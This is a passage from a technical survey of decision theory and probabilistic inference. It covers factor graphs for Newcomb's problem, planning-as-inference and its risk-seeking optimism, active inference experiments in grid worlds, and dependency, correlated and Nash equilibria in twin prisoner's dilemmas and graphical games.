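- *The hypnotist.* He tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box. He then hypnotises the agent, which puts her in the matching decision state with probability 0.99.

In both versions her act always follows her decision state. The joint distribution is the same, and so is the factor graph:

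act – decision state – contents of the box

With the scanner, the causal arrow runs from the decision state to the contents, and with the hypnotist it runs the other way. The expected payoffs are:

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Either version, conditioning on the act** | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| **Scanner, setting the decision state** | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| **Hypnotist, setting the decision state** | $500,000 | $501,000 |

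By causal standards, an agent who could overcome the hypnosis and set her own decision state should take both boxes. She cannot infer this from the factor graph, because it does not show the direction of influence.

A defender of factor graphs can reply that the two kinds of graph agree about every probability and differ only over which operation counts as choosing. For the scanner this is easy to prove. Let b be the act, s the decision state and c the contents of the box. Summing out the decision state leaves a coupling between the act and the contents:

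f(b, c) = Σ P(s) × P(b | s) × P(c | s)

Since the act always matches the state, only the term with s = b remains, and conditioning on b gives P(c | s = b). Setting the state to b gives the same probability, because nothing earlier influences both the state and the contents. An EDT agent with the small factor graph therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as a CDT agent who regards her decision state as what she chooses. This is why Spohn can get EDT's expected payoffs while remaining a causal decision theorist.

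The reply does not make the choice of operation arbitrary. In the hypnotist case, conditioning on the act and setting the decision state give opposite advice, and an experimenter could find out which way the influence runs by changing people's decision states and checking the boxes. If the experimenter instead changed the policy of one of two twins who run the same computation, the other twin's policy would stay the same. That result supports the causal graph as a description of the machines. But the FDT agent never claimed to control its twin's machine. It considers changing the result of the computation itself, which no experiment can do.

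## Writing a goal into the graph and inferring the act

In the procedures described so far, the agent supposes that she performs an act and works out how good the outcome would be. In planning as inference, which Hagai Attias proposed in 2003, she supposes that the outcome is good and infers which act would have led to it. The idea appeals to engineers because it lets a program that computes probabilities on a factor graph also make plans.

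### Treating success as an observation

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard construction. The agent's aims take the form of rewards, which are utilities that she collects step by step and adds up. For each time step, the modeller adds a yes-or-no variable for success and sets

P(success | state, act) = exp(r)

where r is the reward for that state and act. The agent then treats success as something she has observed. She clamps each success variable at "yes" and passes messages back to her act. Clamping the variable leaves a factor exp(r) on the graph, a goal factor. The exponential is convenient because exp(r₁) × exp(r₂) = exp(r₁ + r₂), so a product of factors can represent a sum of rewards. Strictly, exp(r) is a probability only if r is zero or negative, but subtracting the same constant from every reward fixes this without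 changing the inferred act.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an act given success is proportional to

P(a) × P(success | a)

An EDT agent clamps each act in turn and compares the expected utilities. Here the agent instead clamps success and computes the probability of each act. If the outcome of every act is certain and all acts are equally probable beforehand, the two methods agree, because the act with the highest reward is also the most probable given success.

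### Optimism about what the agent does not control

The methods can disagree when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe act gives a reward of 1, while a risky act gives 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 1 for the safe act and 0.8 for the risky one. The goal factor gives them these weights:

safe: e¹ = 2.72

risky: 0.4 × e² + 0.6 × e⁰ = 2.96 + 0.60 = 3.56

If both acts start with probability 0.5, the risky act has probability 3.56/6.27 = 0.57 given success, so the agent infers the worse act.

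Writing the goal into the graph also makes the agent more optimistic about the gamble, although she has no control over it. Given the risky act and success, the good outcome has probability 2.96/3.56 = 0.83, up from 0.4. This happens because the message from the goal factor travels along every line in the graph, so it reaches the result of the gamble as well as the act.

Levine describes the result as risk-seeking. On a log scale, the risky act has a value of log 3.56 = 1.27, compared with its expected reward of 0.8, because one very good outcome can dominate the sum even if bad outcomes are likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this optimism as an artifact of exact inference.

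Making the goal sharper does not help. Multiplying every reward by 2 before taking the exponential raises the probability of the risky act to 0.75. Multiplying by 0.1 lowers it to 0.496, which ranks the acts correctly but hardly separates them. The ranking changes at a multiplier of log 1.5, or about 0.405.

### Using utility as a probability

In a one-shot choice, a different goal factor avoids the wrong ranking. The modeller rescales utility linearly so that the worst outcome has 0 and the best has 1, then uses the result directly as the probability of success. The probability of success given an act is now the act's expected utility on the new scale:

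safe: 0.5

risky: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

With even priors, the safe act has probability 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The ranking is always correct in such cases because linear rescaling does not change which act has the highest expected utility.

The agent's beliefs are even more optimistic than before. The bad outcome now has no chance of counting as success, so the good outcome has probability 1 given the risky act and success. In Newcomb's problem, the same kind of goal factor raises the probability of a full box given two-boxing from 0.01 to 0.91. In the smoking lesion problem, with the earlier figures, it lowers the probability that the agent has the lesion from 0.2 to about 0.05. These wishful beliefs do no harm if the agent uses the inference only to rank her acts, but she should not bet on them.

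The ranking also depends on the prior P(a), which cancels when an agent conditions on her act but not when she infers the act from the goal. In Newcomb's problem, success has probability 0.989 given one-boxing and 0.011 given two-boxing, so an agent with even priors infers one-boxing. If she starts with a 99 to 1 bias towards two-boxing, she infers two-boxing with probability 0.52, while an EDT agent with the same bias still takes one box. Levine assumes a uniform prior and notes that any other prior could go into the reward. That would treat a habitual bias towards an act as a preference for it.

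Liu and Ihler, in *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making*, also use utility as a factor. They multiply it by the probabilities of the uncertain variables and choose the decision rule that gives the largest total. They point out that this product fully specifies the decision problem, so a modeller who wants to avoid arrows could supply it as an undirected graph. But the bias can arise here too. If the graph scores two-boxing 99 times higher than one-boxing, it also raises two-boxing's total. To recover EDT, the modeller has to rescale the scores so that each act has the same total weight before utility is included.

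With several time steps, linear scaling can fail even with uniform priors. Suppose a single draw settles the gamble for two rounds, and the agent must choose the same act in both. On the new scale, her expected total is 1 for the safe act and 0.8 for the risky one. If each round has its own goal factor, the probability of succeeding in both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the safe act and 0.4 for the risky one, so she infers the risky act. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, mention that an extra variable that selects among the rewards might fix this. If it picks one round at random and only that round counts, the probabilities of success are 0.5 and 0.4, so the safe act again ranks first.

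### Letting only the policy change

Levine's own remedy uses variational inference, which turns the calculation of probabilities into a search. The agent considers many distributions q over acts and outcomes and picks the one with the highest value of

average of log(product of the factors) + entropy of q

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally probable. If q can be any distribution, the search returns the exact answer, including its optimism. Levine therefore restricts q so that it can change only the policy, which gives the probability of each act in each state. All other probabilities keep their original values.

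In the example, the good outcome stays at 0.4, and the only free number is the probability p of the risky act. The agent maximises

0.8 × p + 1 × (1 − p) + entropy of the act

The best value of p is e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e¹) = 0.45, so she now prefers the safe act. She still takes the risky act almost half the time, because the entropy term rewards her for being unpredictable. Larger rewards reduce this effect, and multiplying them by 10 lowers p to 0.12. Under exact inference, by contrast, a sharper goal made the error worse.

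*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) instead treats the whole policy as the unknown variable and scores each policy by its expected return. This score averages over chance outcomes before the goal has any influence, so conditioning on success cannot change how likely the agent thinks those outcomes are.

### Planning as its own kind of inference

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues argue that researchers have used "planning as inference" for several different calculations. They compare these in Markov decision processes, where an agent repeatedly observes the state of the world, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the act. All the calculations maximise an expression like the one above, but with different entropy terms:

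- *Marginal inference* uses the full entropy and sums over everything, including the agent's own later acts.
- *MAP inference* uses no entropy and finds the single most probable course of events. In the example it picks the risky act, because winning the gamble has a weight of 2.96 and the safe act only 2.72.
- *Marginal MAP inference* finds the best fixed sequence of acts. An agent who will see a coin before naming the side it shows can always be right, but a sequence fixed in advance is right only half the time.
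- *Planning inference* finds the best policy, which can respond to what the agent sees. Its entropy term is the full entropy minus the entropy of each act given the state.

Subtracting the entropy of the agent's later act matters even when nothing is random. Suppose she picks a room and then a door. The first room has doors worth 2.5 and 0, and the second has two doors worth 2. She should enter the first room and take the better door. Marginal inference adds up the exponentiated values of both doors in each room, as if she might take either. The first room gets e^2.5 + 1 = 13.2 and the second gets 2 × e² = 14.8, so the second room scores higher. Subtracting the entropy replaces this sum with a maximum. Liu and Ihler had already subtracted decision entropies in the same way for influence diagrams.

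This correction does not remove the optimism by itself. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues maximise

(1/λ) × log E[exp(λ × total reward)]

where λ sets the appetite for risk. At λ = 1, the risky act is worth 1.27 and the safe act 1, so planning inference takes the risky act every time and still gives the good outcome a probability of 0.83. It chooses the safe act only if λ is below 0.405. They prove that as λ approaches 0, the problem becomes one of maximising expected reward. In that limit, q has to follow the original transition probabilities, as it does under Levine's restriction.

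The following table compares the methods for the example, with rewards at their original size:

| Method | Probability of the risky act | Probability of the good outcome given the risky act |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition on success, with exp(reward)** | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| **Condition on success, with utility from 0 to 1** | 0.44 | 1 |
| **Fix the gamble, keep the act's entropy** | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| **Let the gamble vary, remove the act's entropy** | 1 | 0.83 |
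| **Fix the gamble, remove the act's entropy** | 0 | 0.40 |

Only the last method maximises expected reward, though the differences are small in environments with little randomness. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that the older types of inference are adequate only in such environments, and report supporting experiments on artificial problems and International Planning Competition tasks. For problems with too many states to list, they derive an approximate message-passing algorithm called value belief propagation.

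### Adding a reason to look

An agent may also need to gather information before acting. Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, gives her a reason to do so by having her minimise a cost called expected free energy. de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, divide it into three parts:

- *Risk* is the mismatch between the states she expects to reach and those she prefers.
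- *Ambiguity* is her uncertainty about what she would observe in a given state.
- *Novelty* is how much she expects to learn about the unknown parameters of her model, such as the layout of a maze. It counts as a benefit, so it lowers the cost.

An earlier version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) shows that ordinary variational inference minimises expected free energy, plus a term for complexity, if the modeller adds suitable factors to the graph. Some of these factors express preferences, and others, called epistemic priors, reward gathering information. The 2026 version also describes how conditioning on a goal makes an agent assume lucky transitions between states.

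The epistemic priors are unusual factors because their scores depend on q, the distribution the agent is trying to find. In *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025) rewrote them as entropy corrections, which puts active inference in the same family as the calculations Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared. They found that parts of the ambiguity and novelty terms cancel.

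To see why the cancellation matters, suppose a rock is equally likely to be good or bad, and a sensor reads its quality correctly 90% of the time. The reading has an entropy of 1 bit before the agent knows the quality and 0.47 bits once she knows it, so its novelty is 0.53 bits. Under the 2025 formula, taking the reading adds 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits to the quantity the agent minimizes. Not looking adds 0, because there is no reading to be uncertain about, so these terms discourage her from looking. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) measures ambiguity with the parameters known. Taking the reading then adds 0.47 − 0.53 = −0.06 bits, so these terms favor looking.

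Nuijten and colleagues also add the planning correction, because rewarding information does not turn marginal inference into a search for the best policy. They say the correction makes the agent maximise expected reward. As the gamble shows, this holds only if her beliefs about chance events also stay fixed.

They tested the combination in three small grid worlds where the agent does not know the layout:

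- In *Frozen Lake*, she must avoid holes. Her sensors are less reliable at a distance, but she can spend a step switching to a mode that makes all later readings almost certain.
- In *RockSample*, she moves on a 4 × 4 grid with three rocks, each good or bad. She can check a rock from a distance, sample it for a reward or a penalty, or leave for a fixed reward.
- In *Wumpus World*, she looks for gold while avoiding a pit and a monster. A scan sharpens her readings for one step, but even an exact reading doesn't show which neighbouring square holds the danger.

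The results are averages over 1,000 episodes:

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary message passing** | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| **Planning correction** | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| **Planning correction, plus a term favouring varied future states** | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| **Earlier active-inference method, without novelty** | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
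| **Full active inference** | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The planning correction alone helped little. In Frozen Lake, both active-inference methods learned to scan, because the scan permanently reduces ambiguity. In RockSample, only the full method checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones, while every other method went straight to the exit.

These results show that the novelty term matters within this family of methods, but not that an agent needs a separate desire for information. An ordinary expected-utility agent can value a check because it will help her decide which rocks to sample, as long as she plans for how her beliefs will change. The experiment did not test such an agent, since all of its planners hold their beliefs about the layout fixed while planning.

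Nuijten and colleagues have no guarantee that their algorithm converges, and they tune one of its settings separately for each environment. Nuijten and Lukashchuk note that the computation their version requires grows with the square of the number of states.

### Which beliefs should stay fixed

None of these grid worlds contains a predictor or a twin. In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the state before she acts, so conditioning on her act and intervening on it give the same probabilities. A planner can therefore keep "everything except the policy" fixed without choosing between EDT and CDT.

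When a hidden state influences both the act and the outcome, the planner must choose which probability of that state to keep fixed. In the smoking lesion problem, she could keep the overall probability of the lesion fixed and smoke, as under CDT, or keep its probability given each act fixed and refrain, as under EDT. Both methods prevent wishful thinking, since the goal no longer affects her belief about the lesion. This application of the restriction is a constructed example, but it shows that preventing wishful thinking does not settle the older dispute between CDT and EDT.

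Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, found a further choice when the agent acts more than once. They model an agent who is part of her environment, so that a hidden state s may carry information about how she will act. EDT extends to this setting in two ways and CDT in only one:

| Theory | Belief about the hidden state |
|---|---|
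| **Action-evidential** | P(s given the history and the next act) |
| **Policy-evidential** | P(s given the history and the whole future policy) |
| **Causal** | P(s given the history) |

A causal agent could also intervene on her whole policy, but Everitt and colleagues prove that this would not change her prediction of what she observes next. An intervention on a later act provides no evidence about anything earlier.

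In one example, a parasite makes its hosts want to pet cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and she may meet a kitten later. A policy-evidential agent treats her plan not to pet the kitten as evidence against having the parasite from the start, so she skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent does not count this as evidence until she meets the kitten, so she sees the doctor.

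In a made-up version of Newcomb's problem with simpler numbers, a host will open the opaque box before the agent chooses. The predictor's forecast matches her act with probability 0.99, whatever she sees in the box. Once she knows its contents, all three theories recommend taking both boxes. Just before opening it, the host offers her a ticket for $300 that pays $1,000 if the box is full. In her model, she is equally likely to later take one box or both.

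A policy-evidential agent conditions on her plan to take both boxes. Given that plan, the box is full with probability 0.01 and the ticket is worth $10, so she refuses it. An action-evidential agent conditions only on buying the ticket, which gives her no evidence about the box. She values the ticket at $500 and buys it, as does the causal agent.

The policy-evidential agent's estimate is better here, because all three agents will take both boxes. The action-evidential agent's mistake comes from the even odds in her model. If her model favoured taking both boxes by 9 to 1, her probability of a full box would fall to 0.108 and she would refuse the ticket. An action-evidential agent therefore needs an accurate forecast of her own behaviour.

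Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent who may look into the box before choosing. Both kinds of evidential agent avoid looking, because they know they would take both boxes if they looked. The causal agent is indifferent, since she will take both boxes anyway.

### Can a factor express that an act is optimal?

When a Bayesian network represents a decision problem, the probability table for the agent's act is missing until somebody solves the problem. Nothing in the network requires the solution to be good, so the modeller imposes that requirement from outside. Labelling the node as a decision shows a reader what to solve for, but the label is the same under EDT and CDT.

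A goal factor adds the agent's aims to the graph by representing the claim that things went well, which is different from the claim that she chose well. Someone who bets her savings on a lottery and wins has chosen badly, even though the outcome is good. An act is optimal if no alternative has a higher expected utility, which depends on outcomes that did not occur and acts she did not perform. A goal factor scores one combination of values at a time, so it cannot compare the expected utilities of different acts.

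A modeller could add a factor equal to 1 for the best act and 0 for every other, but she would have to solve the problem first, and she might have to change the factor whenever another one changed. In Newcomb's problem, for example, lowering the predictor's accuracy from 0.99 to 0.5 would require her to switch an EDT agent's factor from one-boxing to two-boxing. The entropy corrections avoid this work, but they are instructions for searching over q rather than fixed scores on the graph. Liu and Ihler's version requires a list of which variables are decisions and what the agent observes before each one. If a coupling joins a decision to a prediction, the modeller also has to specify whether the agent's belief about the prediction may vary with the agent's act.

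## Games in which the players' choices are dependent

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the probability that the twin cooperates has so far been a fixed part of the agent's model. But the twin also chooses, and her model includes the agent. Game theorists handle this by looking for an equilibrium, a joint distribution over all the players' choices under which no player has a reason to change her own choice. For the twins, the distribution covers the four outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD.

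Whether a player has a reason to change her choice depends on what she expects the others to do if she does. If the choices are independent, she expects the others to keep theirs. If the choices are coupled, she could expect the others either to keep theirs or to change with her, and each expectation leads to a different concept of equilibrium.

### Independent choices

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, the joint distribution is a product:

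p(a, b) = s(a) × t(b)

Here s and t are the players' separate distributions, so the factor graph has no coupling. In a Nash equilibrium, each act that a player performs with positive probability must have the highest expected utility against the other player's distribution. In the twin dilemma, if the twin cooperates with probability q, defecting has an expected utility 1 + q higher than cooperating, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

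### Correlated equilibrium

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium, which allows the players' choices to be dependent, in 1974. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, explains it with a story in which the players agree on a joint distribution, chance picks an outcome from it, and each player learns only her own part of the outcome. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from her part. Kakade, Kearns and colleagues (2003), in *Correlated Equilibria in Graphical Games*, mention the traffic signal as an everyday example, since no driver gains by running a red light.

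Correlation can help both players when they are in conflict. Spohn uses Aumann's payoffs for a game called Hawk and Dove, in which each player either yields or insists:

| | Other player yields | Other player insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Player yields** | 6 | 2 |
| **Player insists** | 7 | 0 |

Suppose a device tells both players to yield with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it picks one player at random, with equal probability, to insist and tells the other to yield. A player told to yield infers that the other was told the same with probability 2/3. Yielding and insisting then have the same expected payoff, 14/3, so she gains nothing by disobeying. A player told to insist knows that the other will yield, so she gets 7 by insisting and would get only 6 by yielding. Each player gets 5.25 on average. In the Nash equilibrium where the players randomise independently, each gets only 14/3 on average,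 or about 4.67.

Mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium in the twins' game. Suppose a device tells the agent to cooperate, and let q be the probability that it has also told her twin to cooperate. Defecting is worth 1 + q more than obeying, so she defects. This holds even if the device always gives both twins the same instruction, in which case q is 1 and she compares 3 for cooperating with 5 for defecting.

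The agent reasons here like a CDT agent. Her instruction is evidence about her twin's, but she holds q fixed when she considers disobeying. On a factor graph, the coupling joins the two instructions, and an equality constraint joins each player's instruction to that player's act. Disobeying removes the agent's constraint but leaves her twin's in place.

### Dependency equilibrium

Spohn, whose argument for one-boxing appears in an earlier section, proposed a different test. A joint distribution over the players' acts is a *dependency equilibrium* if every act that a player performs with positive probability maximizes that player's conditional expected utility, so each player is in effect an EDT agent.

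Let a be an act that the player performs with positive probability and a′ any alternative. The two concepts require:

Correlated: Σ p(b | a) × U(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a) × U(a′, b)

Dependency: Σ p(b | a) × U(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) × U(a′, b)

The sums run over the other player's acts b, and the formulas differ only in the last probability. In a correlated equilibrium, a player who deviates from a to a′ cuts the coupling, so the other player's distribution remains p(b | a). In a dependency equilibrium, she conditions on a′ through the coupling, so the distribution becomes p(b | a′). If the choices are independent, these distributions are equal and both conditions reduce to the Nash equilibrium condition.

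Suppose each twin cooperates with probability 1/2 and both choose the same act with probability 5/7. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3 × 5/7 = 15/7, and defecting has an expected payoff of 5 × 2/7 + 1 × 5/7 = 15/7. Both acts are optimal, so this is a dependency equilibrium. If the twins choose the same act with probability 0.8 instead, this is no longer a dependency equilibrium, because each twin defects half the time although cooperating has a higher expected payoff.

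Other probabilities of cooperating give further equilibria. Let x be the probability that each twin cooperates, and m the probability that one cooperates given that the other does. A defector's twin then cooperates with probability x(1 − m)/(1 − x). The two acts are equally good when

3m = 1 + 4x(1 − m)/(1 − x)

which simplifies to m = (1 + 3x)/(3 + x). Each value of x between 0 and 1 therefore gives an equilibrium with its own payoff and its own coupling strength w:

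| Probability of cooperating | Twin cooperates, given that the agent does | Coupling w | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.419 | 3.24 | 1.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.538 | 2.53 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.714 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.867 | 3.12 | 2.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.949 | 4.65 | 2.85 |

Spohn found a similar family for a dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, where each player's payoff is 1 + x.

### When an act has probability zero

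Both players always cooperate at the end of this family, where x is 1, so the expected utility conditional on defecting is undefined. Spohn therefore approximates the distribution by a sequence of distributions that give every outcome positive probability, and compares the acts' conditional expected utilities as the sequence approaches its limit.

If mutual defection has probability ε, each mixed outcome has probability ε², and mutual cooperation has the rest, then the expected utility of cooperating approaches 3 as ε shrinks to 0. A defector's twin almost always defects too, so the expected utility of defecting approaches 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

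The result depends on the choice of sequence. If each mixed outcome had probability ε and mutual defection ε², a defector's twin would almost always cooperate, and defecting would be worth nearly 5. This sequence fails the test, but that doesn't disqualify mutual cooperation, because Spohn's definition only requires that some sequence pass. Later writers have proposed other ways to treat such cases. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that under one slightly stricter definition, some Nash equilibria are not dependency equilibria.

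The freedom to choose a sequence matters because it includes the freedom to choose the coupling w, which grows without limit in any sequence that supports mutual cooperation. Suppose instead that the twins know from experience that w is 4, and only their separate leanings towards C or D can vary. Spohn's definition does not include this restriction, but it suits imperfect twins. An agent's own leaning cancels when she conditions on her act, so only her twin's leaning affects which act is better. The two acts are equally good when the twin leans towards cooperation by about 3.2 to 1 or towards defection by about 6.4 to 1.

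Each twin can lean either way, which gives four equilibria in which both sometimes cooperate. An agent gets about 2.78 if her twin leans towards cooperation and 1.15 if he leans towards defection. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but mutual cooperation is not. If both twins became nearly certain to cooperate while w stayed at 4, a defector would still expect her twin to cooperate, and defecting would be worth nearly 5. Only exact twins, whose coupling has no upper limit, can be certain to cooperate in equilibrium.

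### Entangled decisions

A dependency equilibrium seems to require each player's act to cause the other's. Spohn first thought of these equilibria in 1982 and dismissed them for that reason. His later defence extends his treatment of Newcomb's problem to two players. Each player has a decision state, and the two states influence each other:

agent's act ← agent's decision state ⇄ twin's decision state → twin's act

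The decision states last long enough for influence to pass back and forth, so the double arrow is not a causal loop. The two acts depend on each other, although neither causes the other.

Prisoners in separate cells have no such contact, but Spohn thinks that rational players should see their decisions as entangled even if they have never communicated, because each then maximises her conditional expected utility. He accepts that they could instead see their situation without the double arrow, in which case they should defect.

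This sounds as though the players adopt a belief because it benefits them, and Spohn raises that objection himself in a dialogue at the end of the paper. He answers that they believe in their common rationality, and that this belief has consequences. But two players who are sure they reason alike could both defect. Spohn makes the same point against the mirror principle, a simpler argument for cooperation, which holds that people in the same decision situation act in the same way. Common rationality leads to cooperation only if rational players already have a reason to settle on the best equilibrium.

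Another objection in the dialogue is that a player who finds herself entangled would do better to break the entanglement and defect. Spohn calls this the hardest question. In the toxin puzzle, an agent who is not fully resolved loses the prize, but a prisoner who breaks her commitment seems to harm only the other player. Spohn settles for the weaker claim that the players may see themselves as jointly committed, and that cooperation is then rational.

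Spohn's diagram does not fit twins who never interact, and neither does the feedback reading of a plain line. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses dependency equilibria for such agents and says the dependence between them may be logical, because their decision algorithms are similar.

### Too many equilibria

Even if the causal question had an answer, a player would still have to know which equilibrium she is in. For example, suppose a couple each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. She gets 2 if they meet at Bach and 1 if they meet at Stravinsky, his payoffs are the reverse, and both get 0 if they go to different concerts. Meeting at Bach for certain and meeting at Stravinsky for certain are both dependency equilibria.

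Never meeting is also an equilibrium of this kind. Suppose they always go to different concerts, with probability 1/2 for each of the two ways to do so. Whichever concert she picks, she expects him to be at the other one, so both acts are worth 0 to her. This isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player who held the other's choice fixed would switch to the same concert.

A correlated equilibrium can also fail to be a dependency equilibrium. If the couple let a fair coin decide where they both go, they get 1.5 each on average. This is a correlated equilibrium, since whoever went against the coin would end up alone. It isn't a dependency equilibrium, because Bach is worth 2 to her and Stravinsky only 1, and if she takes her own choice as evidence about his, she has no reason ever to choose Stravinsky.

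Spohn proved that, in two-player games, any definite pair of acts is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. The proof builds a sequence in which a player who departs from the pair expects the other to play the Nash equilibrium. Departing is then worth no more than the Nash payoff, so neither player gains by it. Treutlein extends the result to many players who are uncertain about one another's values. He says that the concept doesn't constrain the equilibria much, and compares the result to the folk theorems for repeated games, which also allow a very wide range of outcomes.

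Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, calculate the dimension of the set of dependency equilibria in which every act has positive probability. A game with typical payoffs has only finitely many Nash equilibria, but these dependency equilibria usually form a continuous set. When each player has two acts, the set is a curve for two players, as in the twins' family above, and has four dimensions for three players. Their formula gives 1,013 dimensions for ten players.

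An undirected graph can reduce this number by limiting which choices may depend on each other. Portakal and Sendra-Arranz (2024), in *Game theory of undirected graphical models*, give each player a node and write the joint distribution as a normalised product of factors, one for each maximal clique. A graph with no lines gives the Nash equilibria, and a graph with a line between every two players gives the dependency equilibria. For players with two acts each and typical payoffs, they prove that if the set of equilibria isn't empty, its dimension is the number of groups of two or more players who are all directly connected to one another. If three players form a chain, for example, the set has two dimensions because the chain contains two connected pairs.

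A sparser graph leaves fewer equilibria, but any coupling usually leaves infinitely many, so the players still need a way to select one. Spohn suggests that bargaining theory could help, and Treutlein develops this idea with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without agreement. In the twin dilemma, if both players would defect without agreement, mutual cooperation gives each a gain of 2, for a product of 4. No other outcome or mixture of outcomes gives a higher product, so the rule selects cooperation.

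The rule can't single out either concert, because the two are mirror images and the rule is symmetric between the players. It would favour the fair coin, but that isn't a dependency equilibrium. The players must also arrive at the same rule separately. Treutlein considers it too restrictive to assume that all players share the same beliefs about one another's acts unless something produces those beliefs, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation.

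### Correlated equilibria on the game's own graph

With many players, a table listing the probability of every outcome is too long to write down. Kakade and colleagues avoid such tables in *graphical games*, in which a line joins two players if the act of one can affect the payoff of the other. Each player's payoff therefore depends only on the acts in her neighbourhood, which is herself and the players she is joined to.

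A simple game can have very complicated correlated equilibria. For example, two crossings in different cities might each have a traffic light and two drivers. Somebody could synchronise the lights so that the drivers in one city stop exactly when those in the other do. This dependence complicates the joint distribution without changing anyone's payoff, so two separate lights that each kept the same pattern would serve the drivers equally well.

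Kakade and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem in three steps:

1. A player's expected payoff, and what she could gain by deviating, depend only on the joint probabilities of the acts in her neighbourhood. If two distributions agree on every neighbourhood and one is a correlated equilibrium, the other is too, with the same payoffs.
2. Among all the distributions that agree with a given equilibrium on every neighbourhood, choose the one with the highest entropy. It adds no dependence beyond what the neighbourhoods require.
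3. That distribution has the form p(a) = (1/Z) × ψ₁ × ψ₂ × … × ψₙ, with one factor for each player, and each factor depends only on the acts in her neighbourhood.

The result is a Markov network on the game's graph, or equivalently a factor graph with one factor per player. If each of the n players has two acts and the largest neighbourhood has d members, including the player, the factor graph needs at most n × 2^d numbers. For 30 players in a ring, each with two neighbours, that is 30 × 8 = 240 numbers, compared with more than a billion for the full joint distribution.

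If the game's graph is a tree, the network also makes it easy to find an equilibrium. The unknowns are the probabilities within each neighbourhood, which must agree wherever neighbourhoods overlap and leave no player able to gain by deviating. These conditions are all linear, so linear programming can find, for example, the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. On arbitrary graphs, as Ortiz, Wang and Gong recount, finding that equilibrium is intractable, but Christos Papadimitriou later found an efficient way to compute some correlated equilibrium. Another option is to select the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy, and *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria* (Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade, 2007) gives two algorithms that converge to it.

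Kakade and colleagues don't discuss dependency equilibria, but their argument that a compact network is enough also applies to these, at least when every act has positive probability, because a player's expected utility conditional on her act again depends only on the probabilities in her neighbourhood. The linear method doesn't apply, because the condition for a dependency equilibrium compares two conditional distributions, and clearing the fractions leaves products of unknown probabilities. The condition for a correlated equilibrium uses the same conditional distribution on both sides, so multiplying by the act's probability, p(a), makes it linear.

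The lines of a graphical game show whose acts affect whose payoffs, not whose choices are correlated. Two copies of an agent might play separate games and always choose alike. The compact network represents the dependence that affects payoffs, so it can leave this correlation out. Predicting one copy's choice from the other's would require a different graph.

### Factor graphs for teams

Players who all want the same thing don't disagree about which equilibrium to choose, but they may have too much information to process. In *A Graphical Modeling Approach to Simplifying Sequential Teams*, Mahajan and Tatikonda use factor graphs to find what information each member of such a team can safely ignore. Arrows in their graphs run from a factor's inputs to the factor, and from the factor to its output. Some factors describe how the world responds, and others are decision rules that the designer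 has yet to choose.

The algorithm takes the decision makers one at a time. For each one, it finds the rewards her act can influence. It then deletes the arrows from any of her observations that carry no further information about those rewards once her act and her other observations are known. Mahajan and Tatikonda prove that the team can do just as well without those arrows.

In their example, a controller acts three times on a system whose next state depends only on its present state and her act. At the third step she remembers three states and two earlier acts. Given the present state, the other four are irrelevant to her third decision, so the algorithm deletes their arrows into it. It then deletes two of the three arrows into her second decision, so that each act depends only on the present state. If every state and act has two possible values, the number of possible plans falls from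 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, to 64.

Here the graph only simplifies the decisions and doesn't represent any similarity between the decision makers. The proof assumes that the designer can change one member's rule while holding the others' fixed, which is false if the members are copies that have to run the same rule. Suppose two robots succeed only if one goes left and the other goes right, and each can read its own serial number, one odd and one even. If the robots can have separate rules, the designer can send the first left and the second right, so the algorithm would delete the serial numbers as useless. But if both robots must run the same rule, deleting the serial numbers makes them go the same way and fail.

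## Distant agents and the strength of the correlation with them

With a single twin, the correlation has to be strong before cooperating is worthwhile. But an agent can also reason about thousands of strangers whom she will never meet and who face choices like hers. Her choice may be only weak evidence about what each of them will do, but under EDT these weak effects add up.

### Superrationality

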